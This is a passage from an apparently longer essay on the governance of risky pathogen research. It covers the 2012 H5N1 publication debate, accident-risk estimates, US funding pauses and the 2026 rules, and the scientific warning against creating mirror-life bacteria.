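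The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of the papers. It now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had explained that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, which made his virus less frightening than early reports had suggested. The members had also heard that the findings might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Finally, nobody had found a workable way to share the missing methods only with the scientists who needed them.

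The last of these reasons had nothing to do with how dangerous the papers were. By 2012 the experiments were finished, the manuscripts had circulated, and the board could only choose between publication and improvised secrecy that might fail. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. A board that first sees an experiment when somebody wants to publish it has no say in the most important decision, which is whether to do the experiment at all.

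Supporters of the research said that it would help the world watch for a pandemic and prepare vaccines. Critics thought safer experiments could supply most of that knowledge. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated the danger of an accident:

expected deaths = chance that an accident starts a pandemic × deaths in that pandemic

Using past laboratory infections, they put the chance at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each year that one laboratory did such work. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each of those years. Fouchier took his own laboratory's precautions into account and estimated a risk millions of times smaller. Past infections are the better starting point, because laboratories with good precautions on paper have also had accidents, though some of the old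 cases came from laboratories less careful than his in Rotterdam. Neither estimate was firm enough to persuade the other side.

Instead, the government acted after a series of embarrassments. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, admitted mishandling anthrax and H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or easier to catch. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects one by one before paying for them. The reviewers' names and reasoning were secret, and journalists revealed in 2019 that the department had approved further work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories.

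The Covid-19 pandemic and the unresolved argument over whether it began in a laboratory made this arrangement politically impossible to keep. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued broader rules that would take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before they did, President Trump signed an executive order to replace them. He told funding agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more easily spread, until a new policy was ready.

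That policy arrived in July 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the rules and the reaction to them, describes a twelve-page document that bans federal funding for seven kinds of research. These include work likely to make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, and reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent committee will now review any research that might fall into these categories, instead of the agencies that fund it. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years.

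Taking the decision away from the agencies is an improvement, since an agency that wants a project to succeed is a poor judge of whether it should go ahead. The policy's weak point is its definitions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate matters. Lipsitch thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

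The 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 give some support to the critics. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, and these remain suspended. A rule that treats tuberculosis like a pandemic flu will block useful research without preventing the catastrophe that people fear most. Supporters of a strict rule can reply that tuberculosis already kills more than a million people a year and nobody should make it worse. The policy gave agencies 120 days to write the guidance that will settle how broadly it applies.

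### Mirror life

The new US rules also forbid federal funding for mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known organisms use the same form of each main building block, left-handed for proteins and right-handed for DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists have made individual mirror-image molecules. The body breaks these down slowly, so they may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

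Some biologists hoped to build a whole mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them until she and others considered what such a cell might do if it got out. In December 2024 she and 37 colleagues, among them Nobel laureates and immunologists, published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Adamala and her colleagues thought making one would take at least another decade.

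The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was not real. They did not want to stop work on mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce. They asked for further discussion of tools that would be useful for making drugs but would also bring scientists closer to creating a mirror cell.

Critics object that the danger is speculative and far off. A mirror bacterium might starve because much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, although the signatories studied this and concluded that some mirror bacteria could probably find enough. Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, has argued that fear of an organism that is still far off should not hold back research on molecules. His concern is fair, because officials who can't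 easily tell research on molecules from research on organisms may ban both, as the suspension of tuberculosis projects suggests.

The objection that nobody has shown the danger to be real is weaker, because proving it conclusively would require making the mirror bacterium we are trying to avoid. Fermi and Rabi faced the same difficulty with the Super, but the case for holding back is easier to make here. The known medical benefits come from mirror molecules, so the world would give up little by not making the organism. No government is known to be trying to build one, and a country that came second would lose nothing obvious. A mirror bacterium would also make a poor weapon, since it would threaten its makers as much as their enemies.

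A terrorist who wanted to kill indiscriminately might still try to make mirror cells, so it is fair to ask whether the scientists should have published their warning. Like the researchers who reported their software's list of toxic molecules, they told everyone about a danger that few had considered. They had a better reason to publish, because laboratories were already working toward mirror cells without realising the risk, and a private warning could hardly have reached them all. They also expected the work to take a decade, which leaves time to agree on limits. The disarmament panel of 1952 did not have that time.

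In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The American funding ban followed in July 2026. By September no government had passed a law against the research, and scientists still disagreed about whether a ban was wise. The US rules apply only to work that depends on federal money, so a privately funded American laboratory could still legally try to build a mirror bacterium. The administration could not stop it unless Congress passed a law.
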